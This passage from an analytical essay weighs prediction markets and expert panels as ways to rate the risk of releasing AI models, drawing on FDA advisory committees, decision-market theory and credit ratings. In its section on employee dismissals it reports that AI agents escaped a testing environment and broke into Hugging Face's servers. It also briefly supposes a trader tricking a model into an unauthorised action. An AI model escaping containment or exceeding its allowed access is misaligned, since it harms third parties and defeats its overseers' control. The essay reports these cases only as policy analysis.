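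Contracts on an AI model would create a similar temptation, because someone who held an incident contract on Fable 5 could use the model to cause the incident. With *b* at $10,000, the market maker could lose at most $46,000, which is little compared with what criminals can earn from a large cyberattack. In the version where it could lose $414 million, causing the attack could be very profitable. So a sponsor who raises *b* to protect the price also increases the reward for causing the harm.

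An evaluation contract is easier to influence because a few people control the test. The earlier example paid $1 if Fable 5 took over a simulated network in at least 8 of 10 attempts. If the model has succeeded in 7 of the first 9, the last attempt decides the whole payment, and a tester who has bet on failure could give the model worse instructions or less time. Paying 10 cents for each success instead would reduce the temptation, much as Polymarket's average did, because the last attempt would be worth only 10 cents per contract.

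### Who chooses the panel?

Someone also has to appoint a panel's members, pay them and decide what they may read. Suppose there are 15 qualified experts. Three would put the added risk of a release at 0.1%, three at 0.3%, three at 1%, three at 3% and three at 10%. A developer that knows their views can appoint a five-member panel of the three most optimistic experts and any two others, and the median will be 0.1%. A competitor choosing the panel could get a median of 10% in the same way. No expert has to lie, and neither company has to pay more than the usual fees.

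Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs provide some evidence about whether financial ties affect experts' votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest. The study found only a weak link between conflicts and votes, and excluding the people with conflicts would not have changed the overall result at any meeting.

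Pham-Kanter (2014) found a clearer effect in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, which covers almost 1,400 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favour. Members who served on advisory boards only for that company had about five times the usual odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias overall.

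Companies may choose advisers who already like their products, so their payments didn't necessarily change the advisers' minds. The organiser of an AI panel should worry either way, because a panel full of one developer's advisers would probably be too favourable to that developer.

Future work may matter more to a reviewer than the current fee. Suppose a reviewer expects later reviews for the same developer to be worth $100,000, and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting them from 90% to 50%. An honest but harsh report would then cost the reviewer $40,000 on average, even if nobody mentions the later reviews. Unpaid reviewers may still want access to unreleased models for their research.

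The developer can also influence an independent panel by choosing which test results to share. If a model fails a hacking test with four sets of instructions and passes with a fifth, a developer that reports only the four failures is telling the truth but misleading the panel. Panellists therefore need the right to ask for other results and to run tests themselves.

Panellists can also put pressure on each other. The FDA's committees used to vote one member at a time, but the agency switched to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones. Private estimates, as used in the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol, address the same problem, but they don't help if every panellist has the same reason to please the developer.

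### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside reviewers also rely on employees to explain what happened inside a company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult those employees' position can be. That July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

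On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

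The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

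The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help attackers, and METR was able to publish its report. But on either account, the company decides which communications with an outside evaluator break its rules, and employees who misjudge this risk their jobs. An organiser can reduce the problem by agreeing with the company in writing, before the review starts, on what employees may share and who will settle disputes.

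### Safeguards for markets and panels

Position limits cap how much one trader can stake. PredictIt, an American exchange, set the cap at $3,500 per market in 2025, according to Smart and colleagues. With that limit, the developer would need four accounts to stake $12,040, so the exchange would have to check who owned each account. The limit wouldn't stop the competitor, who needs only $204 to raise the price.

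If traders have to give their names to a regulator, the regulator can ban the developer from trading or at least recognise its trades. Public records of each account's trades help even if the names are false, as Dai and colleagues showed by tracing profits on Polymarket. But having to give their names may deter worried employees from trading.

Averaging the price over time protects against brief manipulation, but only if other traders correct the price in the meantime. This worked for bitcoin because so many people trade it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's markets, about three-quarters of the distortion remained after a week, so a one-week average would have included most of it. For a contract with $40 of trading a day, even a monthly average might not help much.

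Selecting a panel at random prevents the developer from choosing experts who will give the rating it wants. If an organiser draws five names at random from the pool of 15 experts, the median will be 3% or more in 29% of draws, and 1% or less in the rest. With a threshold of 2%, the decision would depend partly on luck. Asking all 15 would avoid this and give a median of 1%, but the organiser would still have to decide who belongs in the pool.

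Disclosure lets readers take account of a panel member's interests, but the member still votes. In Lurie and colleagues' study, conflicts were common, yet only 1% of committee members had to step aside. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a more targeted rule that excludes people whose only ties are to the company under review.

Published dissents are probably the most useful of these safeguards for a single release. If four panellists say 1% and one says 10% because the model's safeguards fail in a particular language, other experts can test that claim within days. The organiser can publish the reasons without the dissenter's name, so that the dissenter doesn't lose future access. A market price comes without reasons that experts can test, and the trader who raised it may work for a competitor.

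## What happens to a forecast once it decides the release?

Once a release depends on a rating, the rating can mislead even if nobody has manipulated it. The release decision changes which forecasts anyone can check, and therefore which ones forecasters have an incentive to make.

### Contracts that depend on the decision

A company considering a release wants to compare the chance of harm with and without it. Hanson proposed a market for this kind of comparison in April 1996, according to Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), and organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years. In a *decision market*, people trade one *conditional contract* for each option, and the exchange refunds the trades on any option the company doesn't choose.

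A market on Fable 5 could offer two contracts, each paying $1 if a $1 billion cyberattack happened within twelve months. Buyers of the first would get a refund if Anthropic did not release the model, and buyers of the second would get one if it did. If the first traded at 6 cents and the second at 5, the release would seem to add one percentage point of risk.

An exchange can build these contracts from ordinary ones, as Hanson shows in *Conditional Markets*. It sells a pair of tickets for $1. One pays $1 if the company releases the model, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders can split the "release" ticket again, into "release and attack" and "release and no attack". A trader who swaps 6 "release" tickets for 100 "release and attack" tickets has bet on an attack at a price of 6%. If the company holds the model back, the trader gets the original money back from the "no release" tickets.

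Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) illustrates the appeal of conditional contracts with an election. When a scandal hit Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, the market's probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the party's chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that Platner was lowering the party's chance by about 10 points. This estimate assumes that the scandal affected the party only through his departure. Conditional contracts would have shown the party's chances with and without him directly, and before the scandal, which Marginal Revolution calls "exactly what a decision maker needs". Whether that is right depends on why the decision maker chooses one option over the other.

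### Harm given release and harm caused by release

A hypothetical developer runs a private test on each model and releases it only if the result is good. Of its models, 80% get a good result, and each of these would have a 1% chance of causing serious harm if released. The other 20% get a bad result, and each would have a 21% chance.

Traders can't see the result, but they know the developer's policy. They also know that they will get their money back after a bad result, so the correct price of the contract conditional on release is 1 cent. Yet the risk of releasing the model regardless of the test is

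0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

The price of 1 cent is an accurate forecast for the models this developer chooses to release. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it in place of the developer's judgement. A regulator with a limit of 2% might see the price and decide that the private test is unnecessary, but dropping the test would raise the risk to 5%. A manager might cite the price to overrule a bad test result, and then the risk would be 21%.

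The bias can also make a release look worse than it is. Suppose a developer releases its model only when a rival is about to launch a more dangerous one. The yearly chance of a large attack is 9% if the rival launches and 1% if it doesn't, and the developer's model adds one point either way. The conditional prices will be 10 cents with the release and 1 cent without it, so the release will appear to add 9 points of risk instead of one.

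*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general objection in 2015, and Dynomight revived it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) Dynomight compares conditional prices to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Those people are also richer, thinner and healthier, so the figure is weak evidence for the effect of taking vitamin D.

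Dynomight uses two coins to show that the problem can remain even if the decision maker has no private information and simply follows the prices. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, the trader will receive $1, and if somebody discovers before the market closes that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the organiser will flip A and refund the trader.

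Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed what kind of coin B was a day before the close. According to Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders had bid B far above A until then, but the prices were right at the close. Hanson accepts that the early prices were biased. He also accepts a harder case, in which each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the coin. In that case, the correct price for B before any announcement is about 74 cents, well above its 59% chance of landing heads, and the market may close at that price.

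Hanson replies that both cases follow the same avoidable sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He would run the market immediately before the decision, announce the timing, and let people who have the decision maker's information trade. If the timing is uncertain, traders could price a third option, waiting. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he constructs a case in which the market wrongly advises a company to keep its chief executive, but he finds such reversals rare when he varies the assumptions.

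A reader of Dynomight's essay offered another partial defence. Overpaying for an option is safe only while it is unlikely to win, because a trader who pushes it into first place is held to the bet. The market may therefore still pick the best option even if its other prices are wrong. But ranking the options correctly is not enough to apply a risk threshold, because a regulator with a limit of 2% has to know whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

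Hanson's remedy would work in the private test example. If the developer published the result before trading began, the price would be 1 cent or 21 cents, and either would be correct. But a public market on an AI model will rarely meet his conditions, because developers keep testing until the launch and confidentiality prevents most insiders from trading. A closed market among evaluators on the day of the decision could come much closer to meeting them.

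### Why a warning may earn nothing

Refunds create a different problem even when nothing is hidden from traders. Suppose a regulator will block any model whose price is 2 cents or more. The price is 1 cent, the automated market maker's *b* is $10,000, and a security researcher knows the true risk is 10%.

In a market that didn't affect the release, the researcher would raise the price to 10 cents and expect to earn about $1,445. Here that trade would block the release, so the exchange would refund it and the researcher would earn nothing. The researcher would do better to stop at 1.9 cents, because the regulator would then approve the dangerous model and the researcher could expect to earn about $560 by betting on the harm.

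Traders get paid for showing that a blocked model is safe, but not for showing that an approved one is dangerous enough to block. For example, if the price of a blocked model were 3 cents, a trader who knew that the true risk was 1% could lower the price, which would lead to a release and an expected profit of $92.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example in which a trader also lies about the better option. A manager will hire whichever of two software developers the market thinks more likely to finish a project on time. The prices imply 60% for A and 80% for B. The trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%, so the trader can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The trader can get A hired by pushing B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and the exchange refunds the trader's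 false bet on B.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision maker can give a single expert an incentive to name the best option truthfully. They also showed that with a sequence of experts, if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes every expert's honest forecast the most profitable one. This holds even when each expert considers only the payment for the current forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that ever gives an option no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that nobody will try, no outcome can show which of them is right, so no payment can reward the better forecast.

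### Could a regulator release models at random?

Honest forecasting can pay if every option keeps some chance, however the market turns out. Chen and colleagues divide each payment by the probability of the option that the decision maker takes. If a regulator released 2% of the models that the market rated too dangerous, it would multiply the payments on those releases by 50. The researcher's expected profit from an honest warning would then be

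0.02 × 50 × $1,445 = $1,445

which is the same as in an ordinary market. The less often the regulator releases such models, the larger the payments have to be. With *b* at $10,000 and a starting price of 1 cent, the amounts are:

| Chance of release despite a high price | Payments multiplied by | Most the researcher can lose | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $9,500 | $461,000 |
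| 2% | 50 | $47,700 | $2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $953,000 | $46 million |

*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a way to run such a market with tradable contracts and pass the sponsor's risk to an insurer. The insurance would help the sponsor, but not the people whom a randomly released model might harm.

If a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and the regulator releases it with 2% probability, the chance of harm is 0.2%, a tenth of the 2% limit the regulator accepts for ordinary releases. But if the draw resulted in release, officials would have to release a model they believed had a 10% chance of causing serious harm. They would be under enormous pressure to back out, and traders who expected them to do so would again have no reason to warn anyone. Chen and colleagues say a commitment to random decisions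 is "simply not credible" even for a manager who might have to hire a slower developer.

Developers could also exploit the draw by resubmitting a blocked model with slight changes. A company that did this 35 times would have about an even chance of getting a version released.

Hanson suggests that the decision maker randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. An AI regulator would hold back one in twenty models that had passed, which would cost some developers revenue but put nobody at additional risk. But this would mainly improve the estimate of what happens without a release. In the private test example, every released model would still have had a good result, so the price conditional on release would stay at 1 cent.

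Randomly releasing a model above the risk limit therefore seems unacceptable, at least for irreversible harms. Randomising is easier to justify when both options are within the limit, such as launching this month or next, or giving a feature to half of the users first. The laboratory trial of beginners, which randomised access to AI but used a harmless virus, is a good example to follow.

### When a regulator acts on the price

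A regulator could avoid refunds by watching the price of an ordinary contract on harm and intervening when it rose. But traders would anticipate the intervention, and the price would reflect that.

Suppose a regulator will demand stronger safeguards if it believes a model's yearly risk is above 2%, and those safeguards cut the risk by four-fifths. A model with a risk of 1.5% needs no intervention, so its contract trades at 1.5 cents. A model with a risk of 7.5% will get the safeguards, which reduce its risk to 1.5%, so its contract also trades at 1.5 cents.

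If the regulator knows only the price, the second model has no stable price. At 7.5 cents, the regulator would intervene, so the contract would be worth only 1.5 cents. But at 1.5 cents, the regulator would do nothing, so the contract would be worth 7.5 cents.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for company boards and bank supervisors. A middling share price may indicate an adequate chief executive, or a bad one whom investors expect the board to replace. In the paper's model, traders know the company's condition perfectly, while the board or supervisor has only imperfect information of its own. If that information is precise enough, the board or supervisor can combine it with the price and act correctly. If it is moderately precise, they may still act correctly, but they may also misread the price and intervene too much or too little.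 If it is poor, they can't learn what they need from the price.

This weakens the case for replacing expert evaluation with a market. In the example, the regulator needs a test that can tell a 1.5% risk from a 7.5% risk. The market is least useful to regulators without such a test, even though they have the most to learn.

Bond and colleagues propose several remedies. The authority can publish its own information, watch several prices at once, or sponsor a contract that pays if it intervenes. If the harm contract trades at 1.5 cents and the intervention contract at 95 cents, traders think the model is dangerous and expect the authority to fix it. If the intervention contract trades at 2 cents instead, they think the model is safe. The Polymarket contract on whether the US government would remove access to an Anthropic model was an intervention contract, but it had no harm contract beside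 it.

Relying on prices can also reduce how much information traders put into them. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) considers traders who dislike risk. When the government acts on its own information, it removes some of the uncertainty these traders face, so they bet more on what they know. If it relies more on the price, they face more uncertainty and bet less.

Developers may also learn to design a proposal around the rule. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, which concerns decision markets for digital assets, describes ways for a proposer to make the "pass" contract trade above the "fail" contract without creating value to match the difference. It concludes that the system needs human reviewers. An AI release would also need them, to check that the developer would deploy the same model and safeguards described in the contract.

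### Panels that prevent what they predict

A panel avoids several of these problems. The organiser can ask what would happen if the company released the model regardless of its private test, which is the question with the 5% answer. Panellists get the same fee whether or not the release goes ahead, so they don't directly lose money by giving a warning.

But a panel's warnings become impossible to score if the company heeds them. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the best rater gave a 20% chance of harm to 20 suspect deployments, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and 0.1% to the rest. If the company had withheld those 20, it would have prevented four harms, and the record would contain 980 forecasts of 0.1% and one harm. A rater who always says 0.1% would have the same record, so there would be no evidence that the best rater was better.

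The problem is worse if the company releases the 20 models after adding safeguards that work. The record then shows 20 forecasts of 20% and no harm, so the panel appears to have raised 20 false alarms. An organiser can reduce this problem by recording separate estimates for the original and revised deployments, but can only check the second against what happens.

Panellists who know the threshold may also misstate their estimates to influence the decision. In the earlier panel of five, the median was 1%, below the limit of 2%. The two members who said 3% and 10% can't change the result by exaggerating, but any one of the other three could block the release by saying 3%. A panellist might do this because they think the 2% limit is too lax, and nobody could prove that the estimate was dishonest.

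Fear of blame probably pushes panellists to overstate the danger, because everyone will learn of the mistake if they approve a model that goes on to cause a disaster, but nobody will if they block a harmless one. A panel that depends on the developer for future work also has an incentive to understate the danger, and it is hard to say which incentive would be stronger. Hiding the release threshold from panellists isn't practical when companies publish their safety policies. The organiser could instead ask separately for the probability of harm and for a recommendation on the release, so that a panellist who thinks the threshold is wrong can say so without distorting the estimate.

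### Paying on tests that happen either way

The most promising fix is to pay forecasters based on an outcome that people will observe whatever the company decides. The earlier evaluation contract, on whether a model takes over an institute's simulated network, would qualify if the institute ran the test even when the company withheld the model. If the price were 50 cents and a researcher knew the chance was 80%, raising the price to 80 cents would earn $1,927 on average with *b* at $10,000. The researcher would keep that profit even if the result or the price stopped the release.

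The same tests would make panels easier to check. In the example with 20 suspect deployments, an institute could test all 20 models and compare them with a sample of the others. The results could show whether the panel's warnings matched real differences in capability, though not how much harm the models would have done.

The institute could choose blocked models at random for expensive tests, which is easier to justify than releasing models at random. It might test one blocked model in ten, and the sponsor would multiply the payments by ten. Researchers would then get the same average reward for an honest forecast as if the institute tested every blocked model, and the public would never have access to the dangerous model.

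The sponsor would have to get the developer to agree in advance to provide access for the test, because a developer that has abandoned a model has little reason to keep it running for outsiders.

### Could someone profit by causing the harm?

Raising *b* to deter manipulation also raises the reward for causing the harm. To estimate when that reward becomes large enough to matter, suppose a criminal has a 20% chance of carrying out a $1 billion attack with Fable 5, and the market maker offers the contract at 1 cent. The criminal's most profitable trade is to buy until the price reaches 20 cents. The table compares the expected profit from that trade, before the costs of the attack, with the reward given earlier for a researcher who finds that the risk is 3% rather than 1%.

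| *b* | Researcher's expected reward | Criminal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $132 | $4,300 |
| $760,000 | $10,000 | $326,000 |
| $90 million | $1.2 million | $39 million |

The criminal earns about 33 times as much as the researcher at every size. If the criminal would need $1 million to make up for preparing the attack and risking prison, the contract alone would make the attack worthwhile once *b* reached about $2.3 million. At that size, the sponsor could lose about $10.7 million.

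A payout from the market would probably not be the main motive for a very large attack. Someone able to cause $1 billion in damage could demand a ransom or bet against the victim's shares, and anyone who won millions betting on a disaster would be an obvious suspect.

Minor incidents are more worrying because they are so easy to cause. Prediction markets already attract large sums on trivial questions. *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week. A trader who won a tenth of the money in a market that size would make nearly $70,000. If the market were on whether an AI model would take any unauthorised action on a government website, the trader could perhaps win just by tricking the model into submitting a false form.

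A limit on each trader's stake gives less protection than it seems to. At 1 cent per contract, a trader with $3,500 could buy 350,000 contracts if there were enough sellers, and those contracts could pay out $350,000. For rare harms, an exchange should limit the payout instead.

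## What happened when financial rules were tied to ratings and prices?

Financial regulators have used ratings of individual bonds for most of a century. Committees at credit rating agencies assign the grades, and regulators use them to decide what a bank may hold and how much capital it needs. Since the 2008 crisis, economists have also proposed rules that would respond directly to market prices. Defaults, unlike catastrophes caused by AI, happen often enough to show how well each method works.

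### How a committee grades a bond

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to miss its payments, and often also about how much lenders would lose if it did. At an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P), an analyst studies the borrower's accounts and talks to its managers, who may share confidential plans. The analyst then recommends a rating, a committee votes on it, and the agency publishes the result and keeps it under review. Moody's scale has 21 notches, from Aaa (AAA at S&P) down to C, and the top ten are called "investment grade".

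Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, explain that Moody's grades mainly rank borrowers and don't stand for fixed probabilities of loss. Regulators nevertheless attached fixed consequences to ratings. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules used ratings to set capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under US rules from 2001, a bank typically needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of home mortgages, but only $1.6 million for the same amount of mortgage-backed securities rated AAA or AA, the top two grades. A bank that swapped its mortgages for highly rated securities backed by similar ones could therefore cut its capital requirement by 60%.

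Since the early 1970s, rating agencies have earned most of their money from the companies that issue bonds, which pay for the ratings, rather than from readers. In 2006 Moody's charged most issuers between $1,500 and $2.4 million for a rating.

### How the mortgage ratings failed

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling thousands of loans and dividing the pool into slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses wipe out every tranche below it. The top tranche's safety depends on how many borrowers default at the same time.

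Suppose a pool has 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose that house prices have a 10% chance of falling, and that each borrower's chance of default is 32% if they fall and 2% if they don't. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten. A rater who assumed that defaults were independent could therefore estimate the risk of each mortgage correctly and underestimate the risk of the tranche by a factor of millions.

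*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Many of the downgraded tranches defaulted. According to a research summary from the journal *Review of Finance*, 26.97% of A-rated structured tranches defaulted between 1980 and 2010, while no A-rated municipal or sovereign bonds did. Investors or rules that treated all A-rated securities as equally risky were badly wrong about some of them.

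The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* partly blames rules that required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets. These rules put pressure on rating agencies to inflate ratings so that those investors could buy. Accurate ratings would also have slowed a business that paid the agencies well. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* puts their revenue from issuers at nearly $5 billion in 2006. Individual analysts can face pressure too. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's analysts who were accurate but not overly negative were about twice as likely to get promoted.

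Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the issuers of ordinary corporate bonds paid for their ratings too. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that the agencies' ranking of corporate bonds became more accurate after the crisis began. Separate departments with different incentives rated those bonds, and they had decades of defaults to learn from. Many mortgage products were new, and their designers could adjust them until they just met the agencies' criteria for AAA.

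Who pays for a rating still seems to matter for corporate bonds. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* compares S&P with Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Companies that S&P rated more favourably than Egan-Jones did later defaulted more often than companies on which the two agreed. When Egan-Jones gave the higher rating, there was no significant difference in default rates.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. This took away a reason to inflate ratings, but regulators needed a replacement. For mortgage securities, US bank regulators switched to a formula. For loans to companies, their standard rules now require the same capital whether the borrower is very strong or quite weak, so banks can't lower their capital requirement through inflated grades or by choosing safer borrowers.

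### Did market prices predict defaults better?

Chicago Booth's *Is There a Better Way to Spot Risky Investments* describes a proposal to base ratings on the prices of credit default swaps (CDSs) instead. A CDS works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the issuer defaults. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a seller charging a 3% spread breaks even when the yearly default probability is 5%. The actual probability is usually lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

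Researchers usually compare these measures by their *accuracy ratio*, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. It rescales the AUC (2 × AUC − 1), so it also ignores the size of the forecasts.

Abinzano, Gonzalez-Urteaga and colleagues, in *Performance of default-risk measures*, tested several measures on non-financial companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange from 1986 to 2016. A year ahead, CDS spreads had an accuracy ratio of 91%, bond spreads 70%, a model based on share prices 60%, and credit ratings 41%. These ratios are not directly comparable because the measures covered different companies, since few companies have a traded CDS. Among companies with both a rating and a CDS, ratings also reached 91%.

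Ratings also did better when only bankruptcies counted, not lesser events such as a delayed interest payment. By that measure, they scored above 90% on matched companies, higher than all the market measures. Even five years ahead, their median score was above 85%, compared with about 70% for CDS spreads.

The same pattern appeared much earlier. *Comparative Performance of Rating Systems* (Hickman, 1958) compared agency ratings with bond yields for American corporate bonds from 1912 to 1943. According to the summary in *Ratings Versus Spreads as Indicators of Price Risk* (Fridson, Yavuz and colleagues, 2019), the agencies were better at predicting defaults over a bond's whole life, while the market seemed slightly better over the first year. *On the information content of credit ratings and market-based measures of default* (Gredil, Kapadia and Lee, 2022) also found market measures more accurate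 up to a year ahead, but found that ratings added information at every horizon.

Neither markets nor expert panels clearly beat a formula. *Credit Ratings and Credit Risk* reports that a simple model using public financial data predicted corporate failures better than ratings did. Similarly, in the replication studies, the *p*-value did about as well as people. But the ratings did contain information about a company's tendency to fail when many others do, and it would be worth knowing whether AI models have a similar tendency.

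### Speed, false alarms and stability

In *Credit default swap spreads as viable substitutes for credit ratings*, Flannery and two co-authors studied 15 large financial institutions from 2006 to 2009. CDS spreads reflected new information about as quickly as share prices and much more quickly than ratings. However, they didn't reveal the risks that were building up before 2007, and the signal they gave came too late to prevent the crisis.

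Grades based on market prices also change far more often than agency ratings. Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 issuers, 299 of which defaulted, with grades calculated from share prices. The share-price grades changed 18 times for each change in a Moody's rating. Wang, Moore and Dwyer (*Moody's Market Implied Ratings*) and the index company MSCI give similar comparisons for grades based on other market data.

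| | Agency rating | Market-implied grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio one year ahead, 1999–2005 (Cantor and Mann) | about 80% | 84.6% |
| Unchanged over a year, 1999–2005 (Cantor and Mann) | about 78% | 13.7% |
| Changed by three or more notches in a year, 2015–2018 (Wang and colleagues) | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| BBB grades unchanged after a year, 2010–2011 (MSCI) | 94% | 75% |

Many of the extra changes in market-implied grades seem to be false alarms. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Rebuffs Criticism It Lags The Market* reports a Moody's study of cases where the price of a bond or CDS implied a different grade from its rating. The gap tended to narrow within a year, mostly because the price moved toward the rating. Moody's had an obvious interest in that result, although it also sells the market-implied grades.

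Stability matters because people act on ratings. Some fund managers have to sell a bond when it loses its investment grade, and if the bond regains that grade a week later, they have paid for two trades for nothing. A rule that withdrew an AI model whenever a price rose above 2% could cut off and restore customers' access several times a month.

Cantor and Mann tried to make the share-price grades steadier. Ignoring small changes, however long they lasted, worked better than waiting for a change to persist for several months. They had to ignore all changes smaller than five notches to make the grades about as stable as Moody's ratings, and the grades were then slightly less accurate than the ratings. For an AI rule, this suggests restricting a model when the market price reaches 3%, say, and lifting the restriction only when it falls to 1%. Using two thresholds wouldn't stop someone from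 deliberately pushing the price past one of them.

### Bonds that turn into shares

The *contingent convertible bond*, or CoCo, is the best-studied case of a rule that might have been tied automatically to a market price. It works like an ordinary bond unless the bank that issued it becomes weak enough to hit a *trigger*, at which point the bond turns into shares or loses its value. This reduces the bank's debt without using taxpayers' money.

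Some economists wanted the trigger to be the bank's share price because accounts can keep looking healthy after a bank is in trouble. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11% five days before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Share prices update throughout the trading day, and a bank's managers can't easily control them.

Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, argued that a bond that converts into shares when the share price falls to a set level (a type of "CoCo") may leave no single stable price. Suppose a bank has 100 shares, $200 of CoCos, and $1,000 left after all other debts, and the CoCos convert into 100 new shares if the share price falls to $6. If investors expect no conversion, each share is worth $8 ($800 divided by 100 shares), which is too high to trigger one. If they expect conversion, each share is worth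 $5 ($1,000 divided by 200 shares), which is low enough to trigger it. Both prices are therefore consistent with the bond's terms.

- If traders expect no conversion, each share is worth ($1,000 − $200) / 100 = $8. That is above $6, so the bonds don't convert.
- If traders expect conversion, each share is worth $1,000 / 200 = $5. That is below $6, so the bonds do convert.

Both prices are consistent with the facts, and the bank's condition is the same at either price. A CoCo holder might try to push the price down to $6 by selling shares, because the bonds would then convert into shares worth $500 instead of $200.

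Making conversion good for shareholders creates the opposite problem. Suppose the bonds convert into only 10 new shares, and $750 is left after other debts. Without conversion, a share is worth $5.50, so the bonds have to convert. But with conversion, a share is worth $750 / 110 = $6.82, so they shouldn't. No share price is consistent with the conversion rule, just as no price was stable when a regulator was expected to fix any model that looked dangerous.

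In the example, both problems disappear if the bonds convert into about 33 shares, which are worth $200 at the trigger price. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a single price requires such an even exchange, and that a security without one is open to manipulation. But an even exchange doesn't hurt shareholders, and Sundaresan and Wang considered a painful conversion desirable because fear of it would discourage managers from taking excessive risks.

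Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the earlier paper's main theorem, so its conclusion was too strong. In their model, a single price can exist under a wider range of contract terms, including some that penalise shareholders. The two-price example describes a single moment, whereas traders in their model keep adjusting the price as it approaches the trigger. The danger therefore depends on the contract's details, so regulators still have reason to be careful.

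Other designs rely less on one price. McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, proposed that a bond convert only if both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies fall to set levels. To force a conversion, an attacker would have to move both. But a bank that got into trouble while the index stayed above its set level would get no relief.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, and national supervisors also had doubts about market triggers. Banks have instead issued CoCos with accounting triggers. International rules set the minimum trigger for many CoCos at a capital ratio of 5.125%, and supervisors can order a conversion or write-down earlier if they judge that the bank is no longer viable. Short sellers can't push down a reported capital ratio by trading, and a supervisor can consider evidence that neither the accounts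 nor the share price reflects.

Discretion also has drawbacks. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, its last annual capital ratio was 14.1%, about twice the 7% trigger on its CoCos, so the accounting trigger was never met. The Swiss regulator instead ordered the bank to write off about $17 billion of the bonds, even though shareholders received some money. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal.

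### What carries over to AI models

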